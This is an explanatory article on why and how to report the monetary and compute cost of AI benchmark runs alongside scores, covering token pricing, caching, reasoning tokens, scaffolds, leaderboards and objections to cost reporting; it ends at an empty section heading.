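# Reporting the cost of AI evaluations alongside benchmark results

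## What a benchmark run consumes and what gets published

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers, companies and governments use benchmarks to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real problem reports from public software projects, and a system solves a task if the project's tests pass after the system changes the code. A run is one pass of one system through all the tasks. The published result is usually a single number, the share of tasks solved.

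A run also consumes money, computation, energy and time, but evaluators mostly don't report them. Two systems that score 70% and 71% look almost the same in a table, even if one cost ten cents per task and the other ten dollars. Since at least 2018, researchers have proposed reporting costs alongside scores. What happens during a run determines how hard it is to report its cost and what the figure would mean.

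### One task, from prompt to grade

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. Providers bill by the token. Anthropic charges customers of its Claude Opus 5.5 model $4 per million tokens of input (the text the model reads) and $20 per million tokens of output (the text it writes). Customers pay these charges for inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model rather than train it.

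An agent is a language model that works through a series of steps and uses tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, to complete a task. This takes many exchanges with the model, whereas a multiple-choice question takes one. The software that turns the model into an agent, with its prompts, tools, retries and step limits, is called the scaffold. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified using a scaffold named OpenHands, with four attempts per task. They then examined, round by round, one attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a fault in Astropy, a software library for astronomers.

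In round 1 the agent wrote a plan, so output was the main cost. In round 10 it opened a test file and wrote a small program to reproduce the fault, and the main cost was reading the file's contents as fresh input. In round 17 it wrote a test script, so output was again the main cost. In rounds 23 and 28 it ran tests, and most of the money went on reading the results. In round 31 it summarized the fix.

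Besides these peaks, there is a cost that recurs in every round, because the scaffold resends the model the whole conversation so far, including every file and test result that has come up. Providers reduce this cost by caching the processed form of text the model has already read and charging less when it is sent again. On Opus 5.5, a cache read costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal input price, while storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $5 per million. But a run makes very many cache reads. Bai and colleagues found that, across the 500 tasks, these reads were the largest item in every phase of the work, in both dollars and tokens.

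Everyday use looks similar. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code, which used nearly a billion tokens. Cache reads made up 94.8% of the total, and about 260 tokens were reread for every token written. One engineer's usage is a weak basis for a general percentage, but the mechanism is general. Token use grows with the number of calls and the amount of text replayed at each call. According to *FlowPlan* (2026), caching lowers the price of the replay but not the number of tokens processed.

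Many current models also write reasoning tokens, text in which the model works towards an answer before giving it. OpenAI bills these as output although the customer cannot see them, and a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens for ordinary-length prompts. At that price, a response with 5,000 reasoning tokens and a 250-token answer costs about 26 cents, of which the visible answer accounts for just over 1 cent. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no answer.

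Tools add their own charges. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, and the text each search returns becomes input that the model rereads in later rounds. Some agents also delegate parts of a task to subagents, which are separate instances of the assistant with their own conversations. Claude Code's main log shows only the last call of each subagent, so a total taken from that log would understate the delegated tokens tenfold, according to Vartziotis and colleagues' count.

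The models that Bai and colleagues studied generally used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved, probably because they could not reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. In the most expensive attempts, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

Then the work has to be graded. On SWE-bench Verified, this means running a set of tests. When the output is a report or a piece of research, the grader is often another language model, whose token use adds to the cost.

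### One model, many bills

Running model M on benchmark B therefore has no single price. The article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes what is being tested as a "model × scaffold × token-budget product", and each factor affects the cost.

The scaffold alone can change the cost a lot. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost per completed software feature varied about 2.5-fold between scaffolds, even though the model, the feature and the review standard stayed the same. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a $22,000 sweep across agent configurations that found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks.

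OpenAI lets customers choose how much a model reasons, on a scale that can run from "none" through five intermediate steps to "max". Some models also have a separate "pro" mode that does more work per answer, all of which OpenAI bills for. One model name therefore covers a dozen or so systems with different scores and costs. The token limit matters too, since an agent with a higher limit can keep working and spending after one with a lower limit would have had to stop.

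Identical tokens can have different prices. Anthropic halves its rates for batches of requests that can wait, doubles them for a fast mode on Opus 5.5, and adds 10% for customers who want processing done in the United States. When the prompt is long, OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-6 Astra's input and 1.5 times as much for its output. Anthropic's rates for its recent models are the same for prompts of any length up to a million tokens.

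Finally, the cost of a run varies by chance. Bai and colleagues gave the same agent the same task four times, and the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, token use differed 30-fold.

Token counts alone do not determine what a run costs, because different kinds of token have very different prices. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports an experiment in which researchers cut 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent, and the bill rose by 6.8%. The agent spent extra rounds working out what was missing and rereading it.

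### Run price and evaluation bill

Two quite different sums go by the name of "the cost of an evaluation".

The run price is the total cost of the tokens the system under test uses to answer the benchmark, with each kind of token charged at the provider's list price on a given date. Suppose an agent built on Opus 5.5 works through 100 tasks, and on each one it reads 1,000,000 tokens from the cache, writes 40,000 to the cache and produces 10,000 output tokens. At Anthropic's list prices, each of these three items costs 20 cents, so each task costs 60 cents and the run price is $60. Ignoring the cache and pricing all of the input at the normal rate would give $4.36 per task, about seven times the correct figure.

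The evaluation bill is everything the evaluator pays to produce the result. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, shows how much the bill can exceed the run price. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the model charges for an agent built on OpenAI's o1 at $400 per paper, so the run price is about $8,000. The agent also needs a graphics processor for 12 hours per paper, which adds about $360 for all 20 papers. A cheaper model, o3-mini, grades the replications for $66 each, or $1,320 in total, bringing the bill to roughly $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, twice the run price. Running the evaluation three times for reliability would triple the bill.

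None of those choices changes the cost of running the agent to replicate a paper. Buyers comparing systems want to know that run price, while the cost of the whole evaluation matters mostly to whoever funds the testing. An evaluator can publish the run price without disclosing the evaluation cost.

### Who evaluates, and what they publish

Developers test their own models and announce the scores at release. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table of fourteen benchmarks with scores for up to five models. Anthropic says the scores reflect each model's highest available reasoning effort unless marked otherwise, but gives no cost for any of them. It lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens on the same page, but readers cannot calculate the price of a run without token counts.

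Academic groups run public leaderboards. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in publishing dollar costs and token counts alongside accuracy. Among non-profit institutes, Epoch AI releases token counts with many of its results, and METR compares agents with human experts on research engineering. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has let agents run for millions of steps to see what extra inference compute achieves.

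Commercial evaluators are companies that test models and earn money from the results or from related services. Artificial Analysis is the best-known example. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) link the rise of such firms to evaluation costs that academic groups can no longer afford. They call the firms valuable but complain that the firms share only part of what they know, and that benchmark costs and historical prices were hidden or hard to obtain.

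### How the demand for cost figures arose

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) gave an early general statement of the problem in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*. They argued that benchmarks measured performance but rarely took explicit account of the resources used to achieve it. They listed eight resources: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human intervention, computation, network and calendar time. A later revision, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, adds energy and model size.

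In the simplest version of their framework, the value of a system to a user is

U = B(ψ) − Σ Cₓ(rₓ)

where ψ is performance, B(ψ) the benefit the user gets from it, rₓ the amount of resource x that the system needs, and Cₓ what that amount costs this particular user. Users weigh resources differently, so no single U will suit everyone. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore proposed to judge an advance by whether it expands the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system matches or beats on both score and cost while being strictly better on one. When they plotted 22 papers on recognising handwritten digits by error rate and power consumption, most of the solutions fell short of the frontier.

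They also separated the one-off cost of creating a system from the cost of each later application. As the number of applications grows, the average cost per application approaches the cost of a single application. This was a side remark in 2018, but it describes the present situation rather well.

Two papers about the one-off part appeared the next year. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) measured the power that language models drew during training and converted it into dollars and carbon emissions. One automated search for a better model design had improved English–German translation by 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard translation score, for at least $150,000 of computing. In a project of Strubell's own, training one model cost $52 to $175 at cloud prices, but the project's 4,789 training jobs cost $103,000 to $350,000 in total.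 Strubell and colleagues asked authors to report training time and computational resources with their results.

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, wanted efficiency to count as a criterion alongside accuracy, and asked for a "price tag" on developing, training and running models. They wrote the cost of a result as

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D the size of the training set and H the number of training experiments. In a sample of 60 conference papers, between 75% and 90% of those at each of three leading venues claimed accuracy as their main contribution. Leaderboards, Schwartz and colleagues observed, typically omitted cost altogether.

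Two of the three factors in that formula concern training, which is where most of the money went at the time. Most models were cheap to test, but there were exceptions. Schwartz and colleagues mention that the best version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, cost over $1,000 an hour just to play. In 2020, Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky considered what a model costs its users.

Reasoning models increased how much a benchmark run could consume. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the most interesting new feature was its reasoning tokens, which were hidden from users but billed to them. A developer could now raise a trained model's score by letting it write for longer. By December OpenAI was spending about $3,000 per task to run o1's successor, o3, at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.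 Agents also increased consumption. Bai and colleagues found that agentic coding uses over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code.

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT had to reconstruct the prices of benchmark runs for a study, first released in November 2025, of how the price of reaching a given score had changed. They multiplied token counts from Epoch AI by Artificial Analysis prices recovered from old web pages in the Internet Archive. Epoch had often repeated a benchmark 8 to 16 times and given only the total, so they divided by the number of repeats. Historical prices for cached tokens did not exist. They ignored cached tokens for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because there were few of them. For SWE-bench Verified, where caching is a large part of the cost, they used current prices. They discarded results that did not specify the model version, which left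 138 data points for GPQA-Diamond and 21 for SWE-bench Verified.

The evaluators who ran those tests could have recorded the price of each run at the time. Gundlach and colleagues called on them, and on researchers generally, to "publish price and resource data on evaluations more widely". They argued that without these data, it is difficult to tell whether a higher score comes from a technical improvement or from more computation.

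## The argument for publishing costs with scores

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers can raise a system's score by spending more when it runs.
2. So a higher score alone does not show that a model or method is better.
3. Users bear costs that a ranking by score treats as zero.
4. Readers cannot work out those costs themselves, because token counts are missing.
5. Voluntary reporting will stay patchy unless leaderboards or publishers require it.

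A reader can accept only part of this argument. A researcher who wants to know why a score went up may not care about the price, and a company choosing a model may be satisfied with a good score at a reasonable price, whatever the reason for the score. The evidence is also stronger for some premises than for others.

### Spending more to score higher

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeated attempts give a system more chances to be right. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) cite AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. It solved almost no problems without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They then tested whether simply retrying could match three published coding agents.

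They used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, in a version where every problem comes with example tests. An agent can run these on its own code before submitting it, and separate tests decide the grade. The published agents all rely on running their code and reacting when it fails. LDB debugs the code, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again, and LATS searches through alternative ways of writing the program. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three much simpler methods:

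- Retry puts the problem to the same model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, through four models in all.

They ran every system five times and averaged the results.

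| System | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming added 3.6 points to GPT-4's single attempt for an extra 52 cents. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. LDB has the best score, but its lead of 0.1 points over warming is not significant, and the score comes from a version that Kapoor and colleagues put together. The inventors' version used the cheaper GPT-3.5 for debugging and solved 91.0% for $2.19. None of the papers introducing the three agents gave cost as a headline result. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its new agent with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval.

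These results are from 2024, and the models are out of date. HumanEval was also an easy benchmark. GPT-4 solved nine problems in ten at the first attempt, which left little room for a sophisticated agent to do better, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and debugging may help on harder benchmarks such as SWE-bench. The more important limitation is probably that HumanEval provides example tests. Retrying works there because the tests give the agent a good way to tell when it has succeeded.

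Without a check of that kind, extra attempts can add very little to a score. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can arrange scattered information into a hierarchy. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, high reasoning effort used 12% more tokens and lowered the mean score by 1.0 points, which is within the noise. A majority vote over three runs tripled token use and added 0.5 points. When the researchers used the answer key to pick the best of the three runs on each task, the score rose by 4.5 points, so the runs contained better answers that the system could not identify.

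Elsewhere, more spending usually raises scores, up to a point. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compare a research proposal with a tampered version and judge which is sounder. Every model became more accurate with more compute, but the gains shrank at the high end. The curves on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, typically flatten in the same way. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not always help.

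Joel Becker argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that evaluators often stop spending too soon, and that many scores would rise a lot if models were run until their performance levelled off. Performance in a single long attempt typically levels off. But on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, agents can usually see their score as they work, so a scaffold can run many short attempts and keep the best.

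According to METR (2026), in a July note on metrics of ability, a score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if scores level off early as spending increases, but is less useful if they are still rising. An evaluator who has not recorded spending cannot tell which is the case.

### What a higher score is evidence of

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the effect of a better design from that of extra computation, for teams of agents that read each other's output:

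p(team) − p(single) = [p(team) − f(B)] + [f(B) − p(single)]

Here p(team) is the team's accuracy, p(single) is the accuracy of one model answering once, and f(B) is the best accuracy anyone could get on the team's budget, B, without communication between agents. The left-hand bracket is the contribution of communication, and the right-hand bracket is the improvement possible with the extra budget alone.

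Nobody can measure f(B) exactly, so researchers use a simple method in its place. One study in the *PACE* audit covers 14 model-benchmark pairs. On average, a single answer from one model was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among five agents' initial answers 74.7%, and the same agents' answer after debate 71.5%. The extra attempts added 7.7 points, and the debate then lost 3.2 of them. Comparing debate only with a single answer would hide that loss and show a 4.5-point gain.

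In the audit's nine studies, a team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. The team lost its lead in 53 of these when the single model also had several attempts, and kept it in the other 70. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, these remaining leads count as gains from communication only where the single model used at least as much of the resources being compared.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with several kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Each had the same fixed budget of tokens for intermediate reasoning. With 100 tokens, which is too few for a useful chain of reasoning, the single agent averaged 29.0% and the best kind of team 37.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team 38.0%. Raising the single agent's budget from 100 to 500 tokens therefore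 improved the score by 10 points, more than the 8 points gained by switching to the best team at 100 tokens.

*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) reports that a team of agents scored no higher than a single agent, even with two to three times the computation. Both scored 0.739.

A large difference in score can still reflect a better model. In *Tampered ML*, Anthropic's Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings, so extra computation does not explain its lead. A table of each model's top score, without compute figures, would not support that conclusion.

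Premise 2 is sound, but cost figures rule out only one rival explanation for a higher score, because the scaffold also affects scores. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) states that crediting the model alone requires a design such as testing several models in each scaffold and several scaffolds with each model.

### Costs that a ranking leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, look at leaderboards from the side of the people who use the models. They borrow the economist's notion of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, and treat the leaderboard itself as a consumer of models. This is an unorthodox way to describe a ranking, as they admit, but it lets them compare what a leaderboard rewards with what practitioners want. In symbols, for a model m:

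Leaderboard: U(m) = f(rank of m)

Practitioner i: Uᵢ(m) = gᵢ(accuracy of m, cost of m)

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make only three assumptions about the shape of these functions: a better rank never lowers f, higher accuracy never lowers gᵢ, and higher cost never raises gᵢ. Cost here means any sacrifice needed to use the model, such as its size, energy use or delay in answering.

A practitioner benefits from any gain in accuracy, but a model moves up a leaderboard only when it overtakes another. If two simple models score 78% and 81% and a large one scores 92%, a light model that scores 85% would suit many people. It would not take first place, though, so researchers competing for rank have little reason to build it.

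Since f does not include cost, a model can also take first place while being useless to most practitioners. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had for a time been an example. It led on several tasks, but it was too large for researchers to reproduce in full, and OpenAI restricted access to it.

In one of their own examples, the leaderboard for the language-understanding benchmark SNLI listed each model's size but did not rank by it. Most submissions were still large models, so a cost column may help users choose without changing what researchers build.

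The cost of a benchmark run can also differ from what a user would pay. In NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, the model reads a book once and then gets all the questions about it together. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving the model the whole novel with retrieving only the relevant passages, and found the two about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much in NovelQA's format, but less than a twentieth as much when questions were asked one at a time, as users normally would ask them, because the model then had to process the whole novel again for each question. Caching would narrow the gap today, but a buyer who relied on the cost of the benchmark run would have underestimated how much money retrieval saves.

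Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*. Seven wanted leaderboards to show cost, more than asked for any other missing feature. The sample is tiny, and the interviewers recruited it through one university department and its contacts. Five participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards, and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. People seem to want cost figures, but many may never look at the leaderboards that show them.

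### What readers can work out for themselves

Providers publish their prices, so the question is whether evaluators publish the token counts.

The large surveys of published results give only indirect evidence of how often evaluators report token use, because they record whether a result states the limit on how many tokens the model may write, rather than how many it wrote. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that the token limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) found that 23% of entries stated the limit when each of 31 reporting formats had equal weight. It describes cost itself as underreported and difficult to infer. Some limits may have been lost when people copied results into these databases, but evaluators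 who omit the limit seem unlikely to publish the number of tokens used.

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked whether papers reported costs. By their scoring, none of the papers that introduced eight well-known agent benchmarks disclosed the cost of inference. The SWE-bench paper gave the hardware and hours used to train a model, but not the resources used to run the models on the benchmark. The AgentBench paper gave approximate numbers of model calls, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not count as a cost. Their audit was a pilot with a single auditor, who had to score two of the eight papers from their abstracts and code repositories. Later papers that use these benchmarks may well disclose more.

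It would be expensive for readers to repeat the tests instead. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agents, repeated runs or failed attempts.

Readers may need the underlying records even when an evaluator publishes costs in dollars. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the cost column of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard counts some model calls twice, because its software logged both an outer wrapper and the request inside it, then added the two. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the ten simplest runs were unaffected, but the reported cost of most of the others roughly doubled, which distorted the comparison between runs. The error was found because the leaderboard also publishes its logs.

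### Whether leaderboards need to require it

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that researchers have no explicit incentive to report costs unless leaderboards require it. Conferences could also require it, but models often appear on a leaderboard before they appear at a conference, and a leaderboard puts all the figures in one place.

*DolphinBench* (2026) notes that most benchmarks do not require systems to report cost and latency, the time a system takes to respond. In the field of agent memory, which studies how agents store and retrieve information from earlier work, three benchmarks report such different figures that a reader cannot compare them on a single measure. STATE-Bench gives dollars per task but no latency, MemoryArena gives latency but no total cost, and MemoryAgentBench gives processing times but no monetary cost.

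Developers disclose even less than independent evaluators. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an independent evaluator had published results. The independent evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

This shows that voluntary reporting is patchy, but not that only a requirement can fix it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the papers they audited, only omissions of details that no template required. They would prefer evaluation software to record each run automatically, and they supply patches of around 30 lines that do this for two open-source agents. Automatic records would prevent omissions caused by forgetfulness or inconvenience, but a developer could still choose not to publish the costs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that some researchers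 leave costs out because they make results look expensive.

A leaderboard can remove that choice. ARC Prize plots score against cost per task, so the cost is part of the result. Premise 5 therefore seems right about competitive results, where a high cost is embarrassing, but less clearly right about ordinary academic work, where better software might be enough.

### Objections

Some research aims to find out what is possible at all. The first system to do a task matters whatever it costs, and a cost column could make that breakthrough look like waste. Researchers also have a reason to avoid reporting costs in dollars, since prices vary between providers and change over time.

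Publishing costs does not limit what researchers can spend. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators should control for cost even if they care only about finding innovative designs, because retrying can raise accuracy without any new idea. Researchers studying the limits of a technology also need to know whether they have reached them. In his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that a single number obscures how performance grows with computation, which also matters for safety testing.

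Another objection is that markets already reward cheap models. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky largely concede this. Researchers built DistilBERT, a version of Google's BERT language model, even though leaderboards gave them no reason to. It is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its language understanding. Large buyers can also test models on their own work, and they will learn more from that than from any benchmark.

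This is a good reason to expect that cheap models will exist, but a weaker reason to expect that buyers will recognise them. Providers advertise a price per token, but models differ in how many tokens they need. If one model charges $10 per million output tokens and writes 50,000 on a task, the task costs 50 cents. A model that charges $20 per million and writes 10,000 does the same task for 20 cents. *InfoOrgBench* reports a difference of this size on one group of tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about a fifth of the tokens that GPT-6.1 Sol used. Price competition works better when buyers can see what a task costs, and buyers who cannot afford their own tests depend most on published figures.

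A more serious worry is that once people judge systems by their published cost, developers will try to lower that figure, and there are ways to do so without making the system cheaper.

Developers can choose a measure of cost that flatters their models. When the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B in 2024, it used the number of active parameters, those a model uses to process any given token, as a stand-in for cost. By that measure, an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B. But Anyscale, a company that sold access to both, charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B. Kapoor and colleagues presume that Mistral picked the measure because it made its models look good, and warn that comparisons on several dimensions would stop being useful if every developer did this.

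Developers can also reduce their use of a scored resource by using more of an unscored one. *Twin* (2026) describes a system that learns to play unfamiliar games by building a working copy of each game and planning in it. The benchmark rewards finishing in few actions and ignores tokens, so the system reasons at length before it acts. A version without the copy used fewer tokens, both in total and per scored action. *Twin* reports this tradeoff, but the leaderboard score does not show it. The paper also could not include a rival system, OPINE-World, in its compute comparison because that system's developers had reported no token counts.

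In both cases the problem is publishing only one narrow measure of cost, and the natural remedy is to publish token counts alongside dollar costs and action counts. *DolphinBench* also argues that cost and latency are harder to manipulate unnoticed than accuracy. An evaluator can change an accuracy figure by changing the instructions to the model that grades the answers, and one grading setup accepted about 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic. That is a fair point about manipulation, but cost figures can also be wrong by accident, as the double counting on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows.

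Some of the effort that a cost target attracts is also useful. Kapoor and colleagues took a system that finds the documents needed to answer multi-step questions, and searched for prompts that would keep its accuracy while using fewer tokens. The running cost fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. With GPT-3.5, the search itself cost about $2.71, and the new system became cheaper overall than one with prompts prepared the standard way after 1,350 tasks. A table that gave only the cost per task would show the saving but omit the one-off expense, so the target is safest when evaluators report both costs.

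The last objection is that prices fall, so published costs will go out of date. A reader who sees only today's price could dismiss a method that may be affordable next year. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts alongside dollars so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices, and they built a small web page for doing so. This accounts for changes in price, but not for a newer model that needs a different number of tokens.

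An expensive method can remain a poor choice even after prices fall. Kapoor and colleagues repeated their HumanEval experiment with an older version of GPT-4, which cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for the newer version. Moving to the newer version cut the cost of LATS from $360 to $134.50 and the cost of warming from $3.88 to $2.45, but warming solved more problems than LATS with both versions.

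## Price, computation, energy and time as different measures

Evaluators who want to publish the resources a run used must first choose a measure. They can report dollars, the most familiar measure, or tokens, arithmetic operations, machine hours, energy or elapsed time. The same systems can rank differently depending on the measure.

| Measure | Definition | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| List price | The public charge per token on a given date | The provider's price page |
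| Provider's own cost | What the provider spends on hardware, electricity, buildings and staff to answer a request | The provider's private accounts |
| Token count | The number of tokens of each kind that a model reads and writes | The usage record that comes with each response |
| Arithmetic operations | The multiplications and additions a model performs | An estimate from the model's size and token count |
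| GPU-hours | The number of graphics processors (GPUs) in use, multiplied by the hours they run | Machine logs |
| Energy | Power, added up over the length of the run | Sensors in the hardware |
| Elapsed time | The time from sending a task to receiving the finished answer | A clock |

Converting one of these measures into another requires assumptions about hardware, prices and how busy the machines are, as Emadi (2026) points out in a review of research on AI systems' resource use. The simplest conversion is from tokens to dollars.

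### Working out a run price

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks. On each task, the model processes 10,000 uncached and 40,000 cached input tokens, then generates 6,000 output tokens, 5,000 of which are reasoning.

| Kind of token | Tokens per task | Price per million | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 10,000 | $5.00 | $0.05 |
| Cached input | 40,000 | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| Reasoning | 5,000 | $30.00 | $0.15 |
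| Visible answer | 1,000 | $30.00 | $0.03 |
| Total | 56,000 | | $0.25 |

The run price is 200 × $0.25 = $50.

An evaluator who ignores caching would charge all 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million and get $0.43 per task, which is 72% too high. One who leaves out the reasoning tokens would get $0.10, which is 60% too low. Making both mistakes gives $0.28, which is close to the correct cost, so a plausible total doesn't show that the method is sound.

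These errors affect some systems more than others. Ignoring the cache overstates the cost of agents, which reread their conversations many times, while leaving out reasoning understates the cost of the models that reason longest. Either error can change which system looks cheaper.

Reasoning tokens are easy to miss because providers hide the text and show customers at most a summary. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that they often outnumber answer tokens more than tenfold, so the five-to-one ratio in this example is comparatively low. The usage record gives the number of reasoning tokens, such as the 2,624 for a single call in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), but nobody outside the company can recount them. The price reported for a run of a reasoning model therefore depends on trusting the provider's count.

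### How Artificial Analysis computes cost per task

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index, and publishes a cost per task next to it. When it introduced this figure in June 2026, Artificial Analysis described a plain average: the total cost of running the index divided by the total number of tasks. By August, the company's website described an average weighted by benchmark:

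Cost per task = Σ wᵢ · (Cᵢ / nᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the price of the tokens the model used on benchmark i, nᵢ is the number of tasks in that benchmark, and wᵢ is the benchmark's weight in the index.

The two definitions can produce very different averages because benchmarks differ in size. In the November version of the index, AA-Omniscience has 3,000 short knowledge questions and AA-Briefcase has 91 long office tasks, but each has a weight of 15%. Suppose an index contained only these two benchmarks, equally weighted, and each question cost $0.01 and each office task $5. The plain average would be $485 / 3,091, or about $0.16, and the weighted average would be about $2.51.

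The weighted version is better for comparing cost with the score, because both then use the same benchmark weights. On 30 July the company announced a change to its cost method that raised its estimates slightly and barely affected how models compared. If that change introduced the weights, they had far less effect on the real index than in this invented example.

Artificial Analysis uses the developer's price for a model or, if there isn't one, the median price across all the companies that sell access to it, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*. It takes token counts from the providers where possible. For cached tokens, it uses live measurements of the model's typical cache hit rate instead of the rate during the test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The resulting figure depends less on the luck of one run, but it is an estimate of a typical price and may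 differ from what Artificial Analysis was actually billed.

The calculation counts only the tokens of the model under test. AA-Briefcase also uses other language models to grade the work, and their charges are part of the cost of the evaluation.

A change to the index can alter a model's cost per task even if the model and its prices stay the same, so costs from different versions of the index are not comparable. For example, GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks, had the largest weight of any benchmark in June but was no longer part of the index in November.

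Artificial Analysis also publishes a "blended" price per million tokens, which assumes seven cached tokens and two fresh input tokens for each output token. At the prices in the worked example, the blended price is $4.35. A blended price makes price lists easier to compare, but like any price per token, it does not account for how many tokens a model needs.

### List prices and what lies behind them

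Providers set list prices for business reasons, so a price can differ from the cost of running the model. Suppose the provider in the worked example spends $0.40 on each task but charges $0.25 to attract customers. A buyer pays $0.25 for as long as the subsidy lasts, but a researcher who used that price to judge the model's efficiency would overestimate it, and could not discover the error from public information. If the provider had a large profit margin instead, the researcher would underestimate the model's efficiency.

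Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a partial view of these costs. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) priced enough of each of four kinds of hardware to match the speed of one high-end workstation GPU. The hardware cost $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand, and the electricity cost $500 to $1,700 a year. Even if the hardware lasts five years, it costs $4,800 to $6,800 a year, several times as much as the electricity. These figures are illustrative and leave out cooling, maintenance and the rest of the computer, but they suggest that a provider's cost per request depends heavily on how busy it keeps its hardware, which outsiders cannot see.

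Several companies may sell the same open model at different prices. If three of them charge $0.20, $0.30 and $0.90 for a task, the median of $0.30 is a reasonable summary, but a buyer can pay a third less or three times as much.

Companies that offer the same open model may not be selling identical versions of it. Artificial Analysis reruns three benchmarks on different companies' versions of one open model and compares the results with those of a reference copy. Some versions may lose accuracy because the seller has changed the model's settings or stored its numbers less precisely to save memory (quantization). Combining the highest score from one seller with the lowest price from another would therefore describe a product that nobody offers.

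### Dollars for buyers, computation for researchers

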